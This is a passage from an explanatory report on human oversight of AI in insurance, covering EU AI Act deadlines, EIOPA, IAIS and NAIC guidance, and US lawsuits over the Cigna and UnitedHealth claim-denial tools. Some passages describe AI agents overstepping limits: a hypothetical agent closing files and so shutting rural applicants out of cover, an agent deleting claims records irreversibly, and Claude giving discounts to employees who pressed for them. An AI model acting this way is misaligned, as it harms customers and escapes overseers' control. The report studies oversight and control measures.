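The amending regulation, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The regulation is separate from the pending proposal to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR, although both are called the Digital Omnibus.

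The regulation postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 6, 14, 26 and 27. These sections apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, including life and health insurance, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, and legislators didn't postpone it, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Berg could argue that it already gives him a right to an explanation, because his insurer's system is on the Annex III list. The insurer would reply that no system is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies. The insurer probably has the better argument, but the text is ambiguous.

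If a system was on the market before the new date, the Act's rules for high-risk systems generally apply to it only after its design changes significantly. Parliament and Council explain in the preamble that one unit on the market by then is enough for the whole model to be treated this way. A vendor that makes its first sale in October 2027 could therefore still sell the same design to other insurers in 2030 without meeting Article 14. Public authorities and their providers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but private insurers have no such deadline.

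The exemption gives vendors a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid changing the design. How long it lasts will depend on what counts as a significant change. Insurers regularly refit pricing models to new claims, and the amending regulation does not specify whether a routine refit counts as one.

### Standards and guidelines

The EU delayed the rules largely because supporting documents, including harmonised standards, weren't ready. These standards are technical specifications by European standards bodies, and a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirement it covers. In the amendment's preamble, the European Parliament and Council cite the late standards and the late appointment of national authorities as reasons for the new dates. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules* presents the delay as a way to have the standards in place before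 the rules apply.

The Council of the EU's *Timeline* confirms, however, that the new dates are fixed, so the duties will start in December 2027 even if the standards are late again. A vendor without a harmonised standard has to make its own case that underwriters can oversee its system effectively. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, offers some help in its *Human oversight guideline*, a guide to Article 14 of about thirty pages.

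The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May, have a section on life and health insurance. Hadjistyllis (2026), writing for Europe's actuaries in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, says the guidelines will determine whether life and health pricing models fall within the Act's high-risk rules. That depends partly on the Act's definition of AI, which covers only systems that infer their outputs. Training a model on applicants' medical records clearly involves inference and taking a price from a published mortality table does not, but much actuarial work lies between the two.

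PensionsEurope (2026) wants the Commission to delete a reference to personal pension products from its guidance, arguing that Annex III doesn't mention pensions and guidance shouldn't extend the law. That argument is good for a plain savings product but weaker for a pension that pays a large sum on death, which may in effect be life insurance.

The Commission must also write guidelines on how to apply Article 14 and, since the amendment, the deployer's duties in Article 26. Legislators set no deadline for either, so insurers could appoint and train their overseers before they know what the Commission expects.

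### When the system is an agent

Article 14 fits a system that produces a risk class and waits for a person to act on it. An AI agent instead pursues a goal through many steps, using tools and choosing each next action itself. Suppose Berg's insurer gives an agent the whole application: it requests his records, writes to his doctor, orders a blood test, follows up on late replies, picks a risk class and sends the offer. To save time, the agent starts closing files when a doctor hasn't answered two reminders. Each closure looks reasonable, so there is no single bad output for an underwriter to override, but after a year, people whose doctors work in understaffed rural practices can hardly get cover.

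*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without people. It says the drafters assumed that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility divides neatly between known parties. The paper opens with an experiment in which Anthropic had its AI model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted stock sensibly, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who pressed for them, and no single output explained the loss. The paper adds that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, so many fall outside Article 14.

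An underwriter could approve every step the agent takes, but then the insurer would have little reason to use one. If she only reads monthly statistics, she learns about the rural applicants after they've gone without cover. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) accepts this dilemma and proposes that people exercise oversight before the agent acts. The person responsible would write down the rules, limits and values the agent must respect, and when it must hand over to a human. After the agent has acted, that person would read the logs and the agent's reasons, and revise the limits for the next round.

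The life insurer's limits might be that the agent may not refuse anyone, may not charge more than 1.5 times the standard premium without involving an underwriter, and must hand over any file where a doctor has not replied for 14 days. If the first logs show that most of these files come from rural practices, the insurer could add a rule that the agent phones the practice before the deadline.

Baum and colleagues match their proposal to the abilities in Article 14(4). People can understand and monitor the agent if they can check what it did against the limits. They can interpret its behaviour if the limits express reasons rather than just listing prohibitions. Revisable limits, automatic tripwires and handovers support the abilities to override and stop the agent. Baum and colleagues don't match any part of the proposal to awareness of automation bias. This seems a real omission, since someone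 who reads hundreds of uneventful logs is likely to start trusting them.

The power to override "in any particular situation" is also difficult to supply in advance. Baum and Laux observe that limits set beforehand shape the process but never determine an individual decision. If the agent stays within its limits and still overcharges Berg, somebody must be able to change his offer. Baum and colleagues deal with this by treating advance limits as an addition to intervention, and the handover conditions determine when a person steps in. On that reading, advance limits can count as oversight under Article 14, but an insurer that relied on them alone would probably fall short.

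Another open question is who has to set the limits. Baum and colleagues think the deployer could be responsible for this under Article 26, while the provider has to build an agent that can follow limits and show whether it did. They leave open whether writing detailed limits might count as substantially modifying the system, which would make the insurer its provider. That would be perverse, because the insurers that took the most care over oversight would take on the most legal duties.

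The proposal acknowledges two weaknesses. Written limits and inspection records look like control even if nobody exercises it, so an insurer could produce them purely for the regulator. The account of responsibility also assumes that one person directs the agent, and it needs further work before it applies to an institution such as a life insurer, where the board, the head of underwriting and the compliance team may all want different limits.

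They believe that today's deployed agents probably don't meet their conditions. Their most practical conclusion is that, where effective oversight requires advance limits, organisations should defer high-risk uses until the agents meet those conditions.

Life cover rarely has to start within seconds, so a life insurer can add human review more easily than many other businesses can. The insurer can let the agent gather documents but hold every offer until an underwriter has had a chance to look at it, so that a person can again stop a bad result. This wouldn't help the rural applicants, whose files never reach an offer, unless the insurer also treats closing a file as a refusal and stops the agent from doing it.

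## What do insurance supervisors expect of insurers?

The AI Act's oversight rules probably don't apply to the software that scored Vera Novak's claim, but insurance law does. EU insurers had to follow detailed rules on how they run their business long before they bought any AI. On 6 August 2025, EIOPA explained to national supervisors how those rules apply to AI in its *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management*. EIOPA's page for the Opinion describes a proportionate approach that balances the benefits of AI systems against their risks.

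EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) covers only AI systems that are neither prohibited nor high-risk under the Act. EIOPA left out high-risk systems to avoid overlap with the Act. The Opinion therefore applies to Novak's claims system and to the score that Jonas Berg's home insurer bought, but not to the software that recommended his life insurance premium. Insurance law applies to all three.

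### Oversight as internal control

EIOPA bases human oversight on duties that insurers already have. Solvency II, the directive on insurers' governance and capital, requires effective internal controls at all levels of the company. A 2015 regulation also requires written policies on internal control, internal audit and, where relevant, outsourcing. A 2017 regulation requires companies that design insurance products to keep monitoring and reviewing them. EIOPA describes its task as interpreting provisions that legislators approved when AI systems didn't exist or few insurers used them.

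EIOPA concludes from these duties that an insurer should have effective internal controls over an AI system throughout its life. The Opinion therefore treats oversight as a matter for the whole organisation, set out in policies that define who is responsible for what and when staff must escalate a problem. Article 14 of the AI Act focuses instead on a person who can understand a system's output and reject it.

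EIOPA expects an insurer to assess an AI system's possible impact first, then choose controls to match. The assessment should consider, among other things, how sensitive the data are, how many customers the system affects, whether those customers are vulnerable, and how far the system can act by itself. Novak's claims system processes health data about people who are often old and ill, so it should get close attention. For a system with very little impact, EIOPA's expectations are "very limited".

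The insurer makes this assessment itself, which is a weakness. If the claims department describes the system as only assisting its handlers, the insurer may rate the risk as modest and apply modest controls, even if the handlers confirm nearly everything the system recommends.

EIOPA names several bodies and functions that should take part in oversight. The right-hand column applies its expectations to Novak's insurer.

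| Who | What EIOPA expects | What it could mean for claims like Novak's |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Answers for the overall use of AI and understands how the company uses it | Decides whether software may recommend refusing rehabilitation at all |
| Compliance and audit | Verify that the use of AI complies with the law | Compare refusals with what the policy promises |
| Data protection officer | Verifies that the system processes personal data lawfully | Asks whether a handler's click is meaningful involvement |
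| Actuaries | Control the systems that fall under their own responsibilities | Question a drop in rehabilitation costs that patients' health doesn't explain |

EIOPA's list doesn't name claims handlers. They are included only among the "relevant staff", who should get enough training for their role and help to identify bias. EIOPA doesn't discuss how long claims handlers should have for each file, or whether they need the power to overturn a refusal. It lets insurers add an AI officer or a committee, and outsource some oversight tasks as long as they keep the responsibility.

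EIOPA expects customers harmed by an AI system to have a way to seek redress, but thinks an insurer's existing complaints procedure will normally be enough. The insurer should also explain on request, in simple language, how the system influenced a decision that materially affects the customer. Novak could therefore ask what part the score of 31 played, even though Article 86 of the AI Act gives her no such right. The Opinion is supervisory guidance, so to challenge a refusal she would have to rely on a duty in the underlying law.

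### When nobody can explain the output

Some AI systems that process images, video or text reach their outputs in ways that nobody can fully explain. If there is no suitable alternative, EIOPA accepts that an insurer may use such a system and compensate for the limited explanation with other measures, including stronger guardrails and more human oversight.

Whether human oversight works depends on what the overseer can compare the output with. Suppose a motor insurer's model estimates from photographs that a dented door will cost €1,900 to repair, but doesn't show why. An experienced assessor can price the repair herself from the same photographs or the car, so she can notice that €1,900 is too low without knowing how the model works.

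A travel insurer's model, on the other hand, might rate a claim as 82 per cent likely to be fraudulent because of the way the customer wrote his email. An investigator can read the same email, but she can't work out a probability from its wording herself, so if she looks only at the email and the score, she can only agree with the score or guess. To check the claim, she would have to phone the hotel and ask whether he stayed there. That takes much longer, and an insurer that bought the model to save time may not let her do it.

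An insurer that wants to rely on human oversight instead of explaining its model should therefore be able to say what its staff will check the output against. It should also show that it looked for a simpler model. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), a voluntary body with members from more than 200 jurisdictions, suggests that insurers consider one where the risks are high or the tools for explaining a complex model have limitations.

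### What EIOPA left out of the 2021 principles

The Opinion is less specific than EIOPA's expert group had been four years earlier. It leaves out the group's definition of human oversight and its proposal that a person should validate some outputs before they take effect.

EIOPA put the material it did take from the group's report in an annex, which contains indicators for assessing a system's impact, a list of records to keep and a set of fairness metrics. It presents these as illustrations, not prescriptive guidance, and warns that some of the metrics can conflict with the insurance idea of fairness, under which customers with the same risk pay the same price.

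Most of the eleven entries in the list of records are about the model: why the insurer uses AI, how it prepared the data, which algorithm it chose and how well the model performs. One entry covers the staff who designed and implemented it. No entry covers who handled a customer's case, which documents they opened or why they departed from the score, which are the records Uber lacked in the Amsterdam case.

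This difference probably arises because the expert group could recommend whatever it thought wise, while EIOPA had to tie each expectation to a provision already in force. The provisions on internal control do not cover who reads a surgeon's letter. But the Opinion carries more weight, because it goes to the authorities that supervise insurers and EIOPA will look at their practices two years after publication, from August 2027.

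### Kill switches and a human to turn to

The IAIS published its *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) a month before EIOPA's Opinion. The paper explains how the association's existing principles for supervisors apply to AI and, like the Opinion, adds no new standards. Its guidance on boards and training is similar to the Opinion's, but it goes further on how oversight can fail.

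One of these is confusion over who is responsible. A data scientist may be responsible for a system when the insurer launches it, but responsibility may need to pass to the claims department as the system adapts to new customers. The IAIS suggests a matrix of roles for each stage and a structured handover. It also wants overseers to be independent of the people who developed the model, so that nobody judges their own work.

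Insurers that buy AI systems often have little access to the vendor's code, infrastructure or training data, which can make human oversight less effective. The IAIS suggests that these insurers consider backup systems, mechanical controls on inputs and outputs, and "so-called kill switches", which stop the system under conditions the insurer has specified in advance.

Novak's insurer could have set the system to stop automatically on any day when it failed to process attachments in more than 2 per cent of files, without a handler having to notice the problem. In Baum and Laux's terms, this is anticipatory oversight. But the automatic stop would have helped Novak only if enough other patients had sent scanned letters on the same day.

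A control on individual files would suit Novak's case better. The IAIS says that a system that lacks sufficient confidence under new or unexpected conditions should fail safely or escalate to human intervention. Its example is a chatbot that tells a customer it is 85 per cent confident of its answer about her cover and offers to connect her with a human agent. This requires a system that can detect when it cannot handle a case reliably. The system in Novak's case could not do that, so her insurer would have needed a separate check for unread documents.

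The IAIS is also more definite than EIOPA about what customers can ask for. Customers dealing with an AI system should be able to get help from a person if they need it. If they dispute a decision, the insurer's procedure should let them correct the data behind it and seek human intervention. The paper doesn't specify what the person who intervenes has to do. The second employee at Novak's insurer opened the letter, but just looking at the score again would also have counted as human intervention.

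### The American bulletin

U.S. states regulate insurance and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which in December 2023 adopted a Model Bulletin on insurers' use of AI. A model bulletin takes effect in a state only when that state's insurance regulator issues it. Regulators in 23 states and Washington, D.C., had done so by early 2026, according to *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

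The bulletin is guidance on existing state laws, such as those against unfair trade practices. Under it, insurers should have a written programme of controls over their AI systems, covering governance, risk management and vendors. IAIS reports that the controls should be in proportion to the risk a system poses to consumers.

Under the bulletin, an insurer judging that risk should consider how far people take part in the final decision, along with the kind of decision, the possible harm and how well the insurer can explain the result. The bulletin does not generally require a person to take part, but if nobody does, the insurer should expect to need stronger controls elsewhere.

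That is sensible as long as the people involved actually check the decisions. But this factor also gives an insurer a reason to report that a handler approves every refusal, since this makes the system look less risky and may justify lighter testing. If the handler approves refusals without reading the files, any lighter testing is based on a check that doesn't work.

The bulletin does have an advantage over the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, because it applies both to decisions that AI systems make and to decisions they support. An insurer can't escape state insurance law by putting a person between the software and the customer, so American regulators have less need to settle whether that person's involvement was meaningful before examining the result.

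### From policies to evidence

The NAIC has drafted a set of questions that state regulators can use when they examine an insurer, because a written programme does not show that the insurer follows it. It first called the set the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, then renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to make its purpose clearer. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) explains that the supplement is not a certification, a rating system or a new law.

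Twelve states, including California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida and Pennsylvania, began a pilot in March 2026. Some included the questions in examinations they had already planned, and others sent them as a separate questionnaire. The NAIC published version 5.0 for comment in September and planned to consider version 7.0 for adoption at its fall meeting.

The NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* has four parts. Regulators can start with Exhibit A, in which the insurer counts its AI systems by area, such as claims or underwriting. If the answers suggest little risk, regulators may stop there. Exhibit B covers governance, Exhibit C covers the details of high-risk models, and Exhibit D covers the data the models use.

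In Exhibit B, an insurer whose system directly affects consumers should say whether there is a human in the loop, whether the system processes high volumes, how staff find and resolve errors, and whether the company cut jobs when it introduced the system.

Only staffing figures show how much a human in the loop can do. Suppose a claims department handles 1,200 files a day. With 40 handlers working eight hours each, a file gets 16 minutes. If the insurer brings in an AI system and keeps 12 handlers, a file gets less than five minutes. The insurer can truthfully report a human in the loop in both cases.

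But Exhibit B has a narrative version and a checklist version, and only the narrative version includes this question. The checklist covers staff training and consumer complaints, but not whether a person takes part in decisions. A regulator who sends only the checklist could learn that a company has trained its handlers and still not know whether they can change a decision.

Regulators have reason to press for details about human oversight. NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) contains minutes of an August meeting at which Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, described his conversations with companies. He said that when he asks about governance, they most consistently answer that a human is in the loop. Asked whether insurers had this in writing, he replied that most of it comes up in conversation and that he had not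 seen much documentation.

Imsirovic thinks a company should be able to show an example in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. This is a good minimum test, and Novak's insurer might fail it for first decisions on rehabilitation. The test is still easy to pass, because one override in 50,000 refusals would be enough. Imsirovic similarly considers a monitoring dashboard that never leads to a change to be weak evidence of control.

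### Software that only informs the handler

Regulators also have to decide how far to look into systems that inform a human decision without recommending one. The NAIC revised its definition of "direct consumer impact" between versions 4.0 and 5.0, and the wording now depends on a distinction between three kinds of system:

- **Automation** involves no human intervention. The system refuses the claim and sends the letter.
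- **Augmentation** means that the system suggests an answer to the person who decides, as Novak's did when it recommended denial.
- **Support** means that the system provides information without suggesting a decision or action.

Under this definition, automation and augmentation can have a direct consumer impact. The definition doesn't include support, so an insurer would leave support systems out of its Exhibit A count of models with direct consumer impact but still include them in its total number of AI systems.

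Insurers have a fair argument for this line. Their staff use software to search policy documents, translate letters and look up billing codes. If all these tools counted, regulators would get long lists of harmless software and have more trouble finding the few systems that drive refusals.

Information can determine the outcome of a case even when it includes no recommendation. Suppose Novak's insurer replaced the score with a summary of each file. Hers might read: "Hip replacement, 71, no complications, walks 40 metres with crutches." This is accurate and contains no suggestion, but it leaves out the fourth floor, so a handler who relies on it will probably refuse the claim. Novak would be no better off, even though the system would have moved from augmentation to support.

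Imsirovic, by contrast, included claim summaries for adjusters and the extraction of information from medical records among the uses where the output matters more and review has to be meaningful. For these uses, the reviewer needs enough information, time and authority to question the result.

The NAIC's wording leaves some room for this view. The definition of direct impact applies less to internal tools that "do not determine or materially affect an outcome for a specific consumer", and a summary that causes a refusal does materially affect the outcome. Exhibit C also has an entry for whether a high-risk model automates, augments or supports, so a support system can appear there if the insurer has classified it as high-risk, but the insurer sets the criteria for that classification. Regulators would do better to ask whether handlers usually look at anything besides the software's output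 before they decide.

A score without a recommendation is another borderline case. If the system only gave Novak 31 points, the insurer could call it decision support. In the EU, after the SCHUFA ruling, the score itself might count as a decision if the insurer almost always followed it.

US and EU supervisors also treat older pricing methods differently. The NAIC counts generalised linear models, a regression technique widely used in insurance pricing, in separate columns of Exhibit A. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported the wider scope in September 2026. EIOPA follows the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, which exclude some uses of well-established methods such as linear regression from the definition of AI. This difference matters less in practice because, as EIOPA points out, insurance law requires proportionate controls over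 mathematical models whether or not they are AI.

### Colorado and New York

Colorado and New York wrote their own rules on insurers' models, mainly because they were concerned that outside data, such as a customer's credit history or shopping habits, could lead to discrimination.

A Colorado law of 2021 forbids insurers to use such data, algorithms or predictive models in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, sex, disability and other protected characteristics. The state's insurance regulator issued a governance regulation for life insurers in 2023 and extended it to private motor and health insurers in 2025. The regulation is binding, unlike the NAIC bulletin. It requires an insurer to have board oversight, an inventory of its models, processes for monitoring the models and handling consumers' complaints, and a governance group drawn from departments such as legal, actuarial, underwriting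 and customer service. The insurer must also report to the regulator on its compliance.

In July 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services issued a circular letter, a form of supervisory guidance, on AI and outside data in underwriting and pricing. The department expects an insurer to test whether a model disproportionately affects a protected group. If it does, the insurer should look for a legitimate and fair reason, and then for a less discriminatory method that would meet the same need. An insurer that refuses an applicant or charges more should give specific reasons, and it can't excuse vague ones by saying that a vendor's algorithm is secret.

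That last point would have helped Berg, because his home insurer's underwriter couldn't explain the score of 270. In New York, the insurer would have had to get an explanation from the data company or find other grounds for declining him. But neither state's rules generally require an underwriter to review each application. A company can satisfy most of the rules by testing its models well and keeping good records.

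### Too many forms, or too little protection

Hilton reports in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups heavily criticised the NAIC's tool before the pilot started. At the meeting Hilton covered, regulators expected ten insurers to take part. The industry complains that the exhibits add to the burden of existing examinations. In the published comments on version 2.0, the American Council of Life Insurers submitted its own edited draft, and one respondent suggested leaving the data questions to a separate working group on privacy.

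The complaint has some merit. Exhibit A in version 5.0 has room for 104 counts, eight for each of 13 areas of business. Exhibit C has 15 entries per model, so an insurer with 20 high-risk models would have to write 300 answers. If several states asked for slightly different versions, the insurer would have to redo much of this work.

Version 5.0 partly meets the objection. Regulators should limit the questions to what an examination needs, and may accept answers a company has already given to another state. A company can offer its existing inventory of systems instead of completing Exhibit A. The NAIC also states that the questions about governance create no new requirements. This reassures insurers, but it means that a company whose handlers have 40 seconds per file can answer honestly without breaking any rule.

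While the NAIC was drafting its bulletin in 2023, the Center for Economic Justice, a US consumer group, argued that the draft concentrated on insurers' internal processes when it should have required them to test outcomes for unfair discrimination. On this view, good internal processes do not guarantee that an insurer treats people fairly.

The two complaints can be reconciled, because much of the burden comes from describing processes, while consumer groups are asking for results. A regulator could drop half of the questions about policies and instead ask how many refusals the insurer reversed, for whom and why. That would be less work for insurers that already keep these figures, and failing to keep them is a more serious problem than the reporting burden.

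Connecticut has proposed that insurers continually test AI in underwriting and claims and have mechanisms to halt unauthorised AI actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). The state is also in the NAIC pilot, which doesn't prevent its members from taking other action on AI.

The part about halting unauthorised actions matters most for AI agents. At the August meeting, Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, contrasted a chatbot that misinforms a customer, a mistake an employee can correct, with an agent that irreversibly deletes the company's claims records to free up storage. Imsirovic said that for agents he would want tested permissions, logs of every action, a way to return the process to a safe state and a person with authority to override. He added that insurers mostly use agents in early pilots. Mary Block of Vermont compared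 overseeing agents to supervising an employee who isn't human, and suggested that companies plan for an agent's shutdown as they do for the loss of a key member of staff.

### The file nobody opens

Suppose Novak's insurer does everything that EIOPA and the NAIC expect. The board has approved a policy, auditors check that departments follow it, handlers attend training, and an analyst compares refusals across groups. The system scores 20,000 claims a year and recommends refusing 2,200. In 100 of those 2,200 cases, it has missed a scanned letter that would have changed the result.

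The letters come from many surgeons, and the patients vary in age and income, so refusal rates don't differ much between groups or hospitals. The overall rate is 11 per cent, the same as last year. Few patients complain. Every figure that reaches the board is correct, but nobody can detect the fault from them.

Oversight by governance reveals errors that leave a pattern in the figures, but it tends to miss errors that are spread thinly across cases. Someone also has to read individual files to judge whether a refusal that looks normal was right for the patient who received it.

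If an auditor picked 50 of the 2,200 refusals at random and read each one with its attachments, they would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 100 bad ones. One might be enough to reveal that the system skips scanned letters, and the insurer could then fix the fault and recheck the other refusals.

The auditor would still come too late for a patient who needs the clinic next week. Only a person who reads her file before the refusal goes out can help her in time. EIOPA, the IAIS and the NAIC don't require such a review, although several US states have passed statutes on who must decide when a health insurer denies treatment. An EU supervisor could still insist on a review for claims like Novak's, because Solvency II requires internal controls to be effective. A supervisor could reasonably find that they aren't if sick patients regularly receive refusals that nobody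 has checked against their files.

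## Who must decide when an insurer denies a claim?

More than a dozen American states have rules on how health insurers may use AI when deciding whether to cover treatment. Most of these rules concern refusals on the ground that a treatment isn't medically necessary, as in Vera Novak's case. They don't cover pricing or underwriting, but they are more specific than EIOPA or the NAIC about who must be involved, usually a doctor or another licensed clinician. Some states also require that clinician to look at the patient's records.

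Disputes over two insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth, brought this question to public attention. Both companies deny the main accusations, and neither case has reached trial.

### Cigna and the 1.2 seconds

Patients suing Cigna say that its PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) process checks claims against preset criteria and lets the company's doctors deny the ones that don't match, hundreds or thousands at a time. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, citing documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 denials would take 100 hours of doctors' time.

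InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that Cigna called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the plaintiffs who later sued misunderstood how PxDx works and when the company uses it. In its formal answer to the court, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

The patients' plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used its PxDx algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that argument in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that Cigna could not read the plan as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". A California statute also allows only a licensed physician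 or a competent licensed professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Drozd wrote that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly "cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm".

In ruling on the motion to dismiss, Drozd assumed that most of the plaintiffs' account was true and asked whether it would break the law. He didn't decide the merits, as Courthouse News points out, so their account remains an allegation. He did settle one question of fact in Cigna's favour, finding that PxDx had played no part in the denials that three of the six plaintiffs received, and he dismissed those three plaintiffs' complaints about the process. He also dismissed everyone's claims for unpaid benefits because nobody had identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money, though he let them try again.

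Cigna has since handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In August 2026 the two sides asked in the *Joint Stipulation* (Morbey and Nicholson, 2026) for slightly later deadlines. The plaintiffs would have until 29 October to ask to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and Cigna would have until 11 January 2027 to respond. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. Other patients are suing Cigna in Connecticut over PxDx.

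### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Novak's case is more like that of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Lokken had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to Medicare, the federal insurance for older and disabled people. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026).

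His estate and other customers sued over nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It estimates how much care a patient will need after a serious illness or injury by comparing them with similar patients. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth replaced doctors' judgement with this estimate and made employees follow it under threat of dismissal. Potter, a critic of the industry, adds that naviHealth's internal documents included a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the projected days. For a patient projected to stay 20 days, that would be less than five hours either way, though the company could have measured the target as an average over many patients.

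UnitedHealth's denials about its use of nH Predict differ in scope. In 2023 a spokesman said the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and serves as a guide to the care a patient may need (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025). At the *Motions Hearing* (2024) in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, the company's lawyer denied that AI replaces clinicians' individual decisions. Both statements could be true even if clinicians see the tool's estimate and usually follow it. But the court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) records that UnitedHealth also denied using nH Predict at all.

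In that order, Judge John Tunheim let two of the seven claims continue, both based on the insurance contract. UnitedHealthcare states in its documents that its clinical staff and physicians "make decisions on the health care services you receive", so the court can compare that promise with what the company did. He also excused the plaintiffs from finishing Medicare's four-stage appeals process. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal and paid the few claims that neared the last stage, so nobody could finish the process.

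In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents from as far back as January 2017, including performance reviews and pay data for the medical directors and care coordinators who worked on these claims. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* explains that she included the years before nH Predict because a Senate subcommittee had found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the tool in 2019. The older records provide a baseline. The subcommittee's finding doesn't prove that the software caused the rise, but the pay data may help answer that question because they could show whether clinicians had a reason to agree with the tool's estimate.

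The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the lawsuit as a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). UnitedHealth filed its latest answer to the complaint in September. Humana, which also used naviHealth, must face some claims in a similar suit in Kentucky (Mealey's, 2025, *Judge*).

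### What a 90 per cent reversal rate means

The complaint about nH Predict alleges that when patients appeal refused claims, more than 90 per cent of the refusals are reversed. Critics often cite this figure as the tool's error rate, but it covers only the refusals that patients appealed. Potter reports the further allegation that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. If both numbers are right, then out of 100,000 refusals, patients appealed about 200 and won more than 180, and nobody has re-examined the rest.

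The true error rate could be much lower than 90 per cent, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Some appeals will have succeeded because the patient sent documents that the insurer didn't have the first time. But many patients just out of hospital are not well enough to appeal, however strong their case.

The figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole are less extreme but still bad. Potter reports that in 2023 private plans refused 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation (approval before treatment). Patients appealed about 12 per cent of these refusals and won more than 80 per cent of the appeals. Appeals therefore overturned roughly 300,000 refusals, but patients never appealed about 2.8 million others, so an insurer that relies on appeals to catch its mistakes will miss most of them.

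### What the statutes require

*California SB 1120* (State of California, 2024), which its supporters called the Physicians Make Decisions Act, is the best-known of the state laws. Under it, an AI, algorithm or other software tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or a licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may decide that care is medically unnecessary, and they must do so "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history, where applicable, and individual clinical circumstances.

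Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas followed in 2025, according to Dankwa's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight of Artificial Intelligence in Health Insurance Decisions*. Seven more states passed laws in 2026. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists them with their starting dates: Washington on 11 June, Iowa on 1 July and Alabama on 1 October 2026, Colorado, Georgia and Utah on 1 January 2027, and Illinois on 1 January 2028. Bills in New Hampshire and Louisiana failed, and those in Pennsylvania and Oklahoma were still pending in July 2026.

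All these laws bar software from making the final decision to deny a claim, but they differ greatly in what they require of the human. A useful test is whether each law would allow a doctor to sign fifty denials in a minute, the speed ProPublica reported at Cigna.

| What the law requires | Examples | The doctor who signs fifty a minute |
|---|---|---|
| AI is not the sole basis for the refusal | Nebraska, Alabama | May well comply with the wording |
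| A licensed clinician makes the refusal | New York, Iowa | Complies on paper, but a judge may disagree |
| The clinician uses independent judgement | Arizona, Utah | Almost certainly breaks the law |
| The clinician examines the individual record | California, Washington | Breaks the law |

**AI may not be the sole basis.** Nebraska forbids reviewers to base these decisions solely on an "artificial intelligence-based algorithm", Mondaq reports. In Alabama, AI can't be the only decision-maker, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026). An insurer could argue that a doctor's quick signature was a second basis. The word "solely" raises the same problem in the GDPR, but Nebraska has no equivalent of the SCHUFA ruling or the European guidelines to help interpret it. Alabama's law is a little better because the decision should also reflect the patient's own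 clinical circumstances.

Texas avoids this argument by barring automated systems from making any part of the decision to deny a claim. The doctor who decides quickly would have trouble complying, since the software plainly made part of the decision. But even if a careful doctor read the whole file, looked at the software's score and denied the claim, an opponent could argue that the score made part of the decision. Insurers in Texas would be safest if their clinicians decided before seeing any score.

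**A licensed clinician must make the refusal.** New York requires a "clinical peer reviewer" for every refusal in utilisation review. According to the *State AI Health Tracker*, this law doesn't mention AI but still prevents an insurer from refusing by software alone. Iowa allows AI to do the first review of a request, but a qualified reviewer or clinical peer must make any refusal or downgrade. Georgia requires a clinical peer to participate, and AI may not override that person's judgement.

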